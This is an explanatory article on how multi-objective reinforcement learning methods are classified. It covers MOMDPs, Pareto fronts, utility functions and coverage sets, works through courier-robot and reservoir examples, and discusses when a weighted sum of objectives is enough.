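# How multi-objective reinforcement learning methods are classified, and where ethical methods fit

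## What makes a reinforcement learning problem multi-objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually learns to act in ways that increase its total score. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the program receives several scores at once, one for each goal, such as speed, cost and safety. There is then generally no single best way to behave until somebody decides how to trade the goals off against each other.

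Researchers have built many methods for making or postponing that decision. Some add the scores up with weights, some rank the goals strictly, some maximise one goal while limiting the damage to another, and some produce a set of behaviours for a person to choose from. People who want artificial agents to respect moral rules have used the same methods, sometimes treating ethics as another score and sometimes as a limit. Classifying these methods requires a precise definition of the problem they share.

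### Learning from a single reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery charge, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also drive home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects, and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The robot has to learn from these rewards when to stop searching.

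The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write it as a list of six ingredients:

$$\langle S, A, T, R, \mu, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the expected immediate reward for that step. The distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. In the soda-can example, the battery level meets this condition because how the battery became low doesn't affect what happens next.

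A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each situation. It may leave room for chance, in which case it assigns a probability to each action. A good policy is one that collects a lot of reward over the long run, and the usual measure of that is the discounted return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that it has two effects. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. When a task consists of episodes that are certain to end,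 such as plays of a game, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is then a plain sum of the rewards.

Chance may enter through the environment, the policy or both, so the same policy can produce different returns on different occasions. The value of a policy is therefore its expected return:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu \right]$$

With a single objective, each policy's value is one number, so all policies can be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed. In a finite MDP, at least one policy also does at least as well as every other policy from every state. According to Roijers and colleagues, such an optimal policy need not use randomness or memory of earlier steps. Finding an optimal policy is therefore a well-defined problem, even when solving it would take more computing time than anyone has.

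### From a number to a vector

In an MDP, states and actions can be long lists of sensor readings and motor commands, but rewards, as Sutton and Barto put it, "are always single numbers". The multi-objective model drops that requirement and changes nothing else. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set the two models side by side. A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) has the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor as an MDP. Only its reward function differs, because it returns a vector with one number for each of $d$ objectives:

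$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the vector has length one.

By this definition, a designer can care about several things and still have a single-objective problem. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot arm that receives +1 for each object it moves into place and a small negative reward at every step for jerky motion. The designer cares about both success and smoothness, but the arm receives a single number, and the size of the penalty already sets how much jerkiness is acceptable for an extra object. The problem would be an MOMDP if the arm received separate rewards for placing objects and for moving smoothly. Researchers disagree about whether a single reward could always suffice, but the two kinds of problem still differ in whether the task description fixes the trade-off or leaves it open.

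With vector rewards, the value of a policy is a vector as well:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu \right]$$

The sum runs separately over each component, so the value vector lists the expected total reward of a policy on each objective. ("Value" in this sense has nothing to do with human values, an unlucky overlap in a field that also discusses ethics.)

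Value vectors are only partially ordered, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, it is possible that $V^{\pi}_i > V^{\pi'}_i$ on objective $i$ while $V^{\pi}_j < V^{\pi'}_j$ on objective $j$, so neither vector is larger. Roijers and colleagues point out that a similar ambiguity arises with a single reward, because one policy may do better from one starting state and worse from another. Fixing the starting state removes the ambiguity for a single reward, but not for several objectives.

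The part of the ranking that does survive is Pareto dominance. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \left(\forall i: V^{\pi}_i \geq V^{\pi'}_i\right) \land \left(\exists i: V^{\pi}_i > V^{\pi'}_i\right)$$

The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front.

### A courier robot with three policies

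A small example shows how far dominance can narrow the choice of policy. A courier robot works in shifts, and each shift is one episode. The state consists of the robot's position, the parcels on board and the people nearby, and the actions are choices of route and speed. After each step the robot receives two rewards. One counts parcels delivered beyond the shift's basic load, and the other gives points for caution, such as slowing down at a crossing. Every shift ends, so $\gamma$ can be 1 and the totals are plain sums. Each policy earns the same totals in every episode, so chance plays no role. Only three policies are available.

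| Policy | Extra parcels delivered | Caution points |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 |

The fast policy delivers 10 parcels and scores 0 on caution, the careful policy delivers 0 and scores 10, and the middle policy delivers 4 and scores 4. In any pair of these policies, one delivers more parcels and the other scores higher on caution. No policy therefore dominates another, and all three belong to the Pareto front. A policy with the scores (3, 4) would not, because the middle policy delivers one more parcel with the same caution.

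Adding up each row, or recommending middle as the natural compromise, requires assumptions that the table does not contain. Adding parcels to caution points assumes that one of each is worth the same, even though the designer chose the size of a caution point. Calling middle a compromise assumes that the user wants some of both and would give up six parcels, or six caution points, to have it.

A utility function, also known as a scalarisation function, is a function $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ that turns a vector of results into one number to be maximised. It gives each policy a single score $u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})$, so the policies can be ranked again. A firm that earns money per parcel and cares about nothing else has $u(\text{parcels}, \text{caution}) = \text{parcels}$, and its best policy is fast. A hospital that uses the robot in crowded corridors and doesn't need extra deliveries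 might count only the caution points, and its best policy is careful. The firm and the hospital agree on every fact about the robot, but their best policies differ because their utility functions do.

Researchers usually assume at least a little about $u$. Roijers and colleagues assume that it is strictly increasing, meaning that more reward on one objective, with no loss on the others, always raises utility. Under that assumption a dominated policy can never be the best one, so a method can safely discard it. They thought it would be hard to find a sensible utility function that violates this assumption, but Vamplew and colleagues, including three of the survey's four authors, later described one. An agent that gathers a shared resource might have a utility that falls once it has taken enough, so that it has no reason to take the rest. Their example has a single objective, but the same problem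 can arise with several. If more reward on any objective can lower utility, a method that discards dominated policies may discard the best one.

### Water, floods and power

Conflicts of this kind are easy to find in real problems. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, describe the operation of a water reservoir. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator has to store it through winter and spring. People on the shore want the water level to stay within a certain range, partly to avoid floods. Storing more water reduces the risk of a shortage but increases the risk of a flood. Hydropower, navigation and flood protection further downstream add more objectives.

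The common approach is to build one reward by hand. An engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power and a negative reward for each step with unmet irrigation demand, trains the agent, looks at the result, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues criticise this approach partly because the effect of a weight on the outcome is hard to foresee. Doubling the reward for power, for example, need not double the power generated. They also object to leaving the decision to the engineer, who has to guess a government's preferences and, at the same time, how the agent will respond to the numbers.

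A dam-control task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of realistic test problems, uses a single reward that combines terms for meeting daily demand, avoiding overflows and avoiding starvation effects. PPO, a standard single-reward algorithm, avoided overflows much more effectively than the baseline controllers. But this result cannot show whether the people downstream would have preferred a different balance between overflow and supply, because the balance was fixed before training.

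Hayes and colleagues keep the objectives separate in their own dam example. The state is the amount of water in the reservoir, the action is the amount to release, and the reward vector has one entry for flooding and one for water demand. On average the inflow is too small to meet demand, so better control does not remove the conflict. Training produced 11 results, none of which dominated another. A ministry could choose among them by comparing how well each prevents flooding and meets demand.

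*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models a much larger problem with the same structure, the management of the Nile basin. The agent sets the water release from each of four dams once a month for 20 years, or 240 steps. Its reward vector has four entries: the irrigation deficit in Egypt, the irrigation deficit in Sudan, the reliability of the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and the electricity from Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. To combine these into one reward, an engineer would have to decide how to weigh the three countries' interests against each other. The governments have not settled that question, and their talks over the river have stalled.

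### Why methods need sorting

Two methods can use the same MOMDP, with the same states, actions and reward vectors, and still solve different problems. Roijers and colleagues drew up a taxonomy because they found that researchers often did not specify which problem they were solving. Some methods return one policy for known preferences, while others return a set to choose from later. Some treat an objective as something to trade against others, while others treat it as a limit, so that any policy that breaks it ranks below every policy that keeps it. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) shows that even methods with the same utility function can solve different problems. In its example, a company assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances, and harm rises non-linearly with the dose. The company could apply its utility function to each day's dose,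 to each month's total or to the average over many months. If the function were a weighted sum, the same schedule would be best in every case. With a non-linear function, the best schedules can differ, so a method designed for monthly totals may not suit someone worried about a high dose on a single day. The courier's caution score is similarly ambiguous. If a paper reports a robot trained "with a caution objective", it might mean that delivering enough parcels can make up for less caution, or that it can't, and the reward vector is the same either way.

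## How do the standard surveys sort the methods?

Roijers and colleagues base their taxonomy on three facts that a designer has to add to the reward vector, which doesn't fully specify what the user wants: whether the user needs one policy or several, whether the utility function is linear or merely monotonically increasing, and whether the policy may be stochastic. These facts determine what form a solution takes, before the designer chooses an algorithm.

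A linear utility function is a weighted sum, $u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}$, with positive weights that add up to 1. A utility function is monotonically increasing as long as extra reward never lowers utility. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random.

### One policy or several?

The number of policies a method must find depends on when the user's preferences become available. Replacing a reward vector with a single reward requires choosing a utility function and then constructing an ordinary MDP whose expected return equals that utility. Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios in which one of these steps is impossible, impractical or unwise.

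In the unknown weights scenario, the user learns the weights only after training. The survey's example is a public transport system that tries to keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on lost working time, and the operator pays for pollution with credits bought on a market, so both objectives can be measured in money. But the price of credits keeps changing, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for every possible price, then look up the right one once the price is known.

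In the decision support scenario, nobody can write the weights down. For example, a new train line might make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. One could estimate the loss of the view from the fall in nearby house prices, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Setting weights is even harder when a committee makes the decision and its members disagree. The method therefore computes the alternatives, and people choose one.

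In the known weights scenario, the user can state the utility function before training and needs only one policy. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a wind farm operator who knows how to balance power output against wear on the turbines. If that balance is a weighted sum, standard single-objective methods work. If it isn't, they can fail, because the utilities of the individual time steps no longer add up to the utility of the total return.

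Hayes and colleagues kept these three scenarios and added three more. In interactive decision support, the agent learns about the user while it learns about the environment. For example, a traveller can easily state preferences about cost and time but may struggle to put a number on comfort, so the system shows possible journeys during training and asks the traveller to rank them. The dynamic utility function scenario covers preferences that change over time. A government that orders a submarine may wait more than ten years for it, and a later government may have other priorities. If a set of policies is already prepared, the new government can switch at once instead of making poor decisions while an agent retrains. In the review and adjust scenario, the user inspects the chosen policy before using it and may revise the preferences or even the objectives. City planners might treat pollution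 as one objective until a map of the results shows high levels around a school. They would then split it into two objectives, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places.

The known and interactive scenarios call for a single-policy method, and the other four for a multi-policy method.

### When is a set of policies complete?

A multi-policy method needs a criterion for which policies to keep. The broadest candidate is the undominated set, which contains every policy that is best for at least one utility function the user might have:

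$$U(\Pi) = \left\{ \pi \in \Pi \;\middle|\; \exists u \;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi: \; u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \right\}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all available policies, and $u$ ranges over the functions that the designer considers possible. A coverage set is any subset of $U(\Pi)$ that contains a best policy for each of those functions. It can leave out policies that are only ever tied for best. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighted sum, and a Pareto coverage set contains one for every monotonically increasing function. Every available policy is either dominated by a policy in the Pareto coverage set or has the same value vector as one.

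The courier robot, whose totals are (10, 0) for fast, (0, 10) for careful and (4, 4) for middle, shows how much depends on the range of $u$. With weight $w$ on parcels and $1-w$ on caution, the three scores are:

$$\text{fast: } 10w \qquad \text{careful: } 10(1-w) \qquad \text{middle: } 4w + 4(1-w) = 4$$

Under any weighted sum, the better of fast and careful scores at least 5, so middle is never the best policy. The undominated set therefore contains only fast and careful. The convex coverage set contains the same two policies, since each is the only best policy for some weights. If the designer allows every monotonically increasing utility function, middle can be the best policy. For example, a user whose utility is the smaller of the two totals gets 0 from fast, 0 from careful and 4 from middle. The undominated set and the Pareto coverage set then both contain all three policies.

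The undominated set and the coverage set could differ if the robot had a fourth policy with totals of 5 and 5. At equal weights, this policy would tie with the fast and careful policies, so it would belong to the undominated set for weighted sums. A convex coverage set could still omit it, because a user with equal weights would be just as well off with the fast policy.

### The six kinds of solution

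Roijers and colleagues combine the three answers into six cases. They call a policy stationary if it depends only on the current state, and non-stationary if it can also depend on other things, such as the number of steps so far.

| Utility function | Policies needed | May the policy use chance? | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy |
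| Linear | Several | Makes no difference | A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Monotonically increasing | One | No | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary |
| Monotonically increasing | One | Yes | One random mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
| Monotonically increasing | Several | No | A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones |
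| Monotonically increasing | Several | Yes | A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, as ingredients for mixtures |

The linear cases are simple because the weighted sum of the total rewards equals the total of the weighted rewards. Any choice of weights therefore turns the MOMDP into an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so choosing actions at random or based on the time step has no advantage. That one policy is enough when the user's weights are known, but unknown weights require a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for each possible choice of weights.

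Without linearity this argument fails, as Roijers and colleagues show with an example adapted from D. J. White (1982). It has one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always takes the third action gets a discounted total of (10, 10). An agent that alternates between the first two gets about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. But a stationary policy, which looks only at the state, cannot alternate. If the user rules out random policies, the search therefore has to include non-stationary ones, which makes the problem considerably harder. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mossé, 2026) presents a framework that handles both stationary and non-stationary policies in tasks that never end, where existing methods of the same type could handle only episodic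 tasks.

An easier option is for the agent to toss a fair coin at the start to choose between the first action and the second, then stick to that choice. Its expected total is (15, 15), which again beats (10, 10). In general, mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set can match or dominate every other policy, so the method only has to find the policies in that set. Similarly, the courier can toss a coin before each shift to choose between fast and careful. It then averages 5 parcels and 5 caution points, so the middle policy is no longer worth keeping.

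That holds only for a user who cares about averages, because the whole table is based on scalarised expected returns (SER), a criterion that averages results over episodes before applying the utility function. On any single shift, the coin-tossing robot still scores nothing on one of its two objectives.

There can also be moral reasons to rule out chance. Roijers and colleagues mention the treatment of patients, where a coin toss may be inappropriate, and Hayes and colleagues reject any policy with some probability of opening the dam gates and draining a reservoir above a town. The drawback is that ruling out chance can make a Pareto coverage set necessary. This happens in only one of the six cases, where the user also needs several policies and may have non-linear preferences.

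### Start from the user or from the Pareto front?

This last result counts against the common practice of assuming from the start that the Pareto front is the right answer, which Roijers and colleagues call the axiomatic approach. In the utility-based approach, which both surveys defend, the designer first collects what is known about the user's utility function and decides which kinds of policy are acceptable. The designer then uses this information to derive the set to compute, chooses an algorithm that can find it, and plans how the user will select from it.

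The practical argument for starting from utility is that it avoids unnecessary work. A Pareto front may contain a huge number of policies, many nearly identical and some useless to the user. For example, a mining company that sells several minerals at market prices has a linear utility function, so it never needs a policy like the courier's middle one.

Hayes and colleagues add that the axiomatic approach distorts how researchers score their methods. A popular score is the hypervolume, the size of the region of results that a set of policies dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. If that point is (−1, −1) in the courier example, the fast and careful policies together have a hypervolume of 21. Adding the middle policy raises it to 37, although no user with a weighted sum would choose that policy.

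The case for the axiomatic approach is that designers often know very little about the user. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the utility-based approach needs a closed-form utility function specified in advance. This overstates what Roijers and colleagues require, since they let the function stay implicit in the user's thinking and need only some assumption about its general type. The objection applies better to the many methods that represent every possible user by a vector of weights. If the designer wrongly assumes a weighted sum, the courier's set lacks the middle policy, so the user cannot choose it. Computing the whole front protects against that mistake.

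When the designer knows only that utility is monotonically increasing and allows only deterministic policies, both approaches lead to the Pareto front. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) targets the front on these grounds, assuming an unknown utility function and deterministic policies. The reasoning in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is looser. It defines utility as a weighted sum but describes a good approximation of the Pareto front as the usual goal, even though a convex coverage set would contain an optimal policy for every such utility function.

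A designer can compromise between the two sets by tolerating a small loss $\epsilon$ on each objective. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the middle policy also stands in for one with totals of 4.1 and 3.9. Another compromise is to assume that, for the same overall sum, the user prefers a more equal split between objectives, which can also shrink the set. Vamplew and colleagues also apply the utility-based approach to problems with a single reward, for instance where the user cares about risk.

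### Sorting by timing and by algorithm

Other classifications are based on what happens during training. One sorts methods by whether preferences enter before learning (a priori), after it (a posteriori) or during it (interactively). Hayes and colleagues describe an interactive method called Q-steering. The user names a target result, and the agent switches among several base policies so that its average reward approaches the target. The user can look at what the base policies achieve and change the target at any time.

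The surveys also divide methods by what the agent learns. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state and choose the action with the best estimate. With several objectives, the agent stores a vector of estimates for each action and uses the utility function to compare them. But the learning rule still relies on rewards adding up, so it can fail when utility is not linear. Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly, based on its overall results, so they can work with any utility function. They usually produce stochastic policies, which makes them poorly suited to a user who requires a deterministic one.

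Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, classify methods for training deep neural networks in general, including reinforcement learning. They first distinguish "decide-then-optimize", where the designer settles the trade-off and trains for one solution, from "optimize-then-decide", where training must approximate the whole front. They include interactive methods as a third branch, but knew of no such work in multi-objective deep learning.

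At the next level, the surveys sort methods by mathematical technique. Scalarisation combines the objectives into one number. Multiple-gradient descent looks for a change to the network that improves all objectives at once, but the designer can't control which compromise results. Evolutionary algorithms vary a population of solutions and select among them, and continuation methods move along the Pareto front from one solution to the next. Both usually require too much computation for large networks unless researchers modify them or combine them with other techniques.

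For reinforcement learning, Peitz and Hotegni change the scheme, because in their view showing a Pareto front to a human decision maker is not what reinforcement learning is for. In their scheme, the designer can fix the weights in advance, set a rule that adjusts them, or train several value functions, one of which is selected by a rule or a user's weighting while the agent is running. Their view is hard to reconcile with the reservoir example, where Hayes and colleagues want a local council or government to compare the results and choose. A robot that must react within a second does need an automatic rule, but a dam operator has time to consult people.

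Peitz and Hotegni also see no real conceptual difference between deep methods and the rest, since how a method handles several objectives hardly depends on how the agent stores its estimates. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) found that the earlier surveys had dealt mainly with solution concepts, so in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* they sort algorithms more finely, by how each one splits a problem into single-objective ones.

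### Why one method can carry several labels

Roijers and colleagues classify problems and the solutions that fit them, while the division into value-based and policy-search methods applies to algorithms. Suppose an engineer trains the courier by Q-learning, with a weight of 0.7 on parcels and 0.3 on caution. The method is value-based, linear, single-policy and a priori. It returns the fast policy, which scores 7, against 4 for the middle one and 3 for the careful one. If the engineer repeats the training with 20 different weightings and lets the hospital choose among the resulting policies, the method becomes multi-policy and a posteriori, even though the learning algorithm is the same.

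Papers use the labels "single-policy" and "multi-policy" inconsistently. Many recent methods train a single neural network that takes the user's weights as an input and adjusts its behaviour to them. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these methods single-policy and cites Roijers and colleagues for the distinction, although their taxonomy prescribes a single policy when the weights are already known. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining such agents' behaviour, lists preference-conditioned policies under multi-policy methods. Hayes and colleagues use both senses in one survey. Their table of problems puts changing preferences under "multiple policies", while their review of algorithms describes a "single-policy approach" that worked best when preferences changed in real time.

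The confusion comes from counting networks in one case and behaviours in the other. Behaviours matter more to the user, so a method that lets the user choose a trade-off after training works as a multi-policy method, however many networks it stores.

Surveys from 2025 keep the division between single-policy and multi-policy methods and add to it. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) write about the systems behind chatbots, for which training many separate policies is very expensive. They add "meta-policy" methods, which train a few policies and then combine them into one that can adapt to different preferences. They acknowledge that their own version still performs worse than the two older types. The new category describes how a method builds its policies rather than how many policies a user needs, which is the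 basis of the older division.

*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) groups methods by technique into those that scalarise the objectives, balance gradients or learn a whole Pareto set. Paunova's *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats all of multi-objective reinforcement learning as one of four categories, alongside methods that break a single reward into interpretable components. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) still opens its review of earlier work with the basic split, and criticises single-policy methods because they may need retraining when requirements change and users may be unable to quantify what they want.

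Constraints have no row of their own in the six-case table. Roijers and colleagues treat them as a variant of the MOMDP that is not their focus. For ethical methods this is a serious gap, since a moral rule is often more naturally a limit than a quantity to maximise. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) found that no survey had covered the field's ethical side, and wrote one. A grouping by how the user's wishes enter the method gives constraints a place:

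- weighted sums, which let a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate;
- non-linear utility functions, for which that rate can depend on how much of each objective the agent already has;
- priorities and constraints, which protect some objectives from being traded away;
- sets of policies, which leave the choice until after training;
- learned preferences, which the method infers from people's choices, rankings or behaviour.

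## When is a weighted sum of objectives enough?

A weighted sum is enough when the user would trade the objectives against each other at a fixed rate. Using the linear utility function $u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ is called linear scalarisation. If the courier robot has a weight of 0.7 on parcels and 0.3 on caution, one extra parcel makes up for losing 2⅓ caution points, whether it is the first parcel or the tenth and however careful the robot already is.

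### From several rewards back to one

Roijers and colleagues show in one line why this assumption simplifies the problem so much:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right)\right]$$

The weights can move inside the expectation because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. They can move inside the sum over time because multiplying a total by a weight is the same as multiplying each of its terms. The expression $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1}$ on the right is a single number, so an engineer can use it as the reward for each step and leave the rest of the MOMDP unchanged. The result is an ordinary MDP, and any policy optimal for it is also optimal for the user.

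Most other utility functions don't allow this. Suppose the user cares about the smaller of the two totals, and the courier earns (1, 0) in one step and (0, 1) in the next. The totals are (1, 1), so the smaller total is 1. But the smaller reward in each step is 0, so adding the smaller rewards gives 0.

A weighted sum turns the reward into a single number, so standard algorithms work without modification and their convergence proofs still hold. Tabular Q-learning, for example, converges to the optimal values of a finite MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that it no longer matters whether the user applies the utility function to each episode and then averages, which is the criterion called expected scalarised returns (ESR), or averages first, as in SER. Keeping the objectives separate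 during learning can still help, since in large problems the separate values may be easier to estimate than their weighted sum.

The assumption is most natural when every objective has a market price, as it does for the company that mines several minerals. But Roijers and colleagues note that the owner might prefer a site with a little of each mineral to a richer site with only one, because it would satisfy clients with different interests. A mineral's value per kilo can also change under a contract. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that has promised to deliver a certain amount and faces a penalty and a damaged reputation if it falls short, so the kilo that completes the order is worth far more than the next one.

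### Policies that no weight can select

No weight $w$ on parcels makes the courier's middle policy the best one. Middle always scores 4, while fast scores $10w$ and careful scores $10(1-w)$, so middle beats fast only if $w$ is below 0.4 and beats careful only if $w$ is above 0.6.

A graph with parcels on the horizontal axis and caution on the vertical axis shows why. For any given weights, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and maximising the score means pushing that line outwards until it touches the last available policy. Middle lies below the line between fast and careful, so the last policy touched is always one of those two. A policy with totals of (6, 6) would lie above the line between fast and careful, and would be the best for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

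The same thing happens with any number of objectives. Weighted sums can select only policies on the convex hull, which in this field means the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Suppose some mixture of policies $A$ and $B$, with proportions $p$ and $1-p$, is better than policy $C$ on every objective. Then, for any positive weights,

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{C} < p\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{A}) + (1-p)(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{B}) \leq \max\left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{A},\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{B}\right)$$

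The last step holds because an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. So whatever the weights, at least one of $A$ and $B$ scores higher than $C$, even if $C$ is on the Pareto front.

The inequality also points to a defence of weighted sums, which is that the designer can use a mixture whenever one is better than $C$. The courier's coin toss between fast and careful averages (5, 5), which dominates the middle policy, and so does any mixture that picks fast with a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Roijers and colleagues explain why mixtures of policies in the convex coverage set are always good enough. If a policy had a value vector beyond everything these mixtures can achieve, it would be better than all of them for some weights. But the convex coverage set contains a best policy for every choice of weights, so no such policy exists. The designer does have to mix policies that are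 neighbours on the hull. If the (6, 6) policy existed, it would lie between fast and careful on the hull and dominate a coin toss between them.

This reply is correct for averages, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum never has a reason to toss the coin. At $w = 0.5$, fast, careful and every mixture of them score 5, and at any other weight one of the two pure policies beats all the mixtures. Somebody who prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a non-linear preference, and has to use it to set the odds. Weighted sums are still a good way to find the policies to mix.

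### Choosing the weights

Even when a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find, partly because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the designer awards ten caution points for each slow crossing instead of one. The robot has the same options as before, but careful now has 100 caution points and middle has 40. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, fast used to beat careful by 7 to 3, and now careful beats fast by 30 to 7. The designer can correct for the new scale by changing the weights. But rescaling a reward can't make middle the best policy, because it has the same effect as changing the reward's weight.

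Behaviour also doesn't change in proportion to the weight. Raising the courier's weight on parcels from 0.49 to 0.51 increases deliveries from 0 to 10, and raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing. An engineer who wanted a few more parcels could try many weights without ever getting them. The discount factor complicates this further. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent whose choice between small gold nuggets nearby and larger ones further away depends on both the discount factor and the sizes of the rewards.

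Hayes and colleagues call the usual trial and error "a semi-blind manual process". The engineer stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best. They compare two studies of a wet clutch, in which a controller moves a piston to engage the clutch quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first study's. Multi-policy methods make this search systematic, and some ethical methods calculate a weight that guarantees the required behaviour.

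A single reward also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner wants to know why it didn't swerve. An agent with one reward can only report that the value of swerving was 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have made damage to the vase very unlikely but raised the probability of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute that estimate or the priority the robot gave to avoiding the dog over protecting the vase.

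Developers of language models face the same choice of weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents, which are language models that look up information before answering a question. Their reward is a score for the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving information. Both scores range from 0 to 1, so the retrieval bonus can never lift an answer that scores 0 above one that scores 1. It can reverse smaller differences, though. An answer that scores 0.5 with full marks for retrieval gets a total of 0.75, which beats an answer that scores 0.7 with none. The paper applies several coefficients to 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five, and counts how often the bonus changes the ranking within a group. This is an easy way to see how a weight affects the rewards before training, but it doesn't show what the agent will learn from them. The arithmetic is the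 same when the scores come from several reward models, which are networks that predict human judgements.

### Can a single reward express every goal?

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs more than one reward. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field. The hypothesis allows for problems with several objectives, as Roijers and colleagues point out, but it implies that such a problem can always be converted into an ordinary MDP.

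Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is Enough" (2021), proposing that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence in general. They imagined an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate to beaches, understand the tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. They thought a single reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives, and regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases.

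Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations miss part of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent some preferences, such as a strict ranking of objectives. They also argued that scalar reward is the special case, since a single reward is a reward vector of length one. This is true but doesn't show that anyone needs a longer vector.

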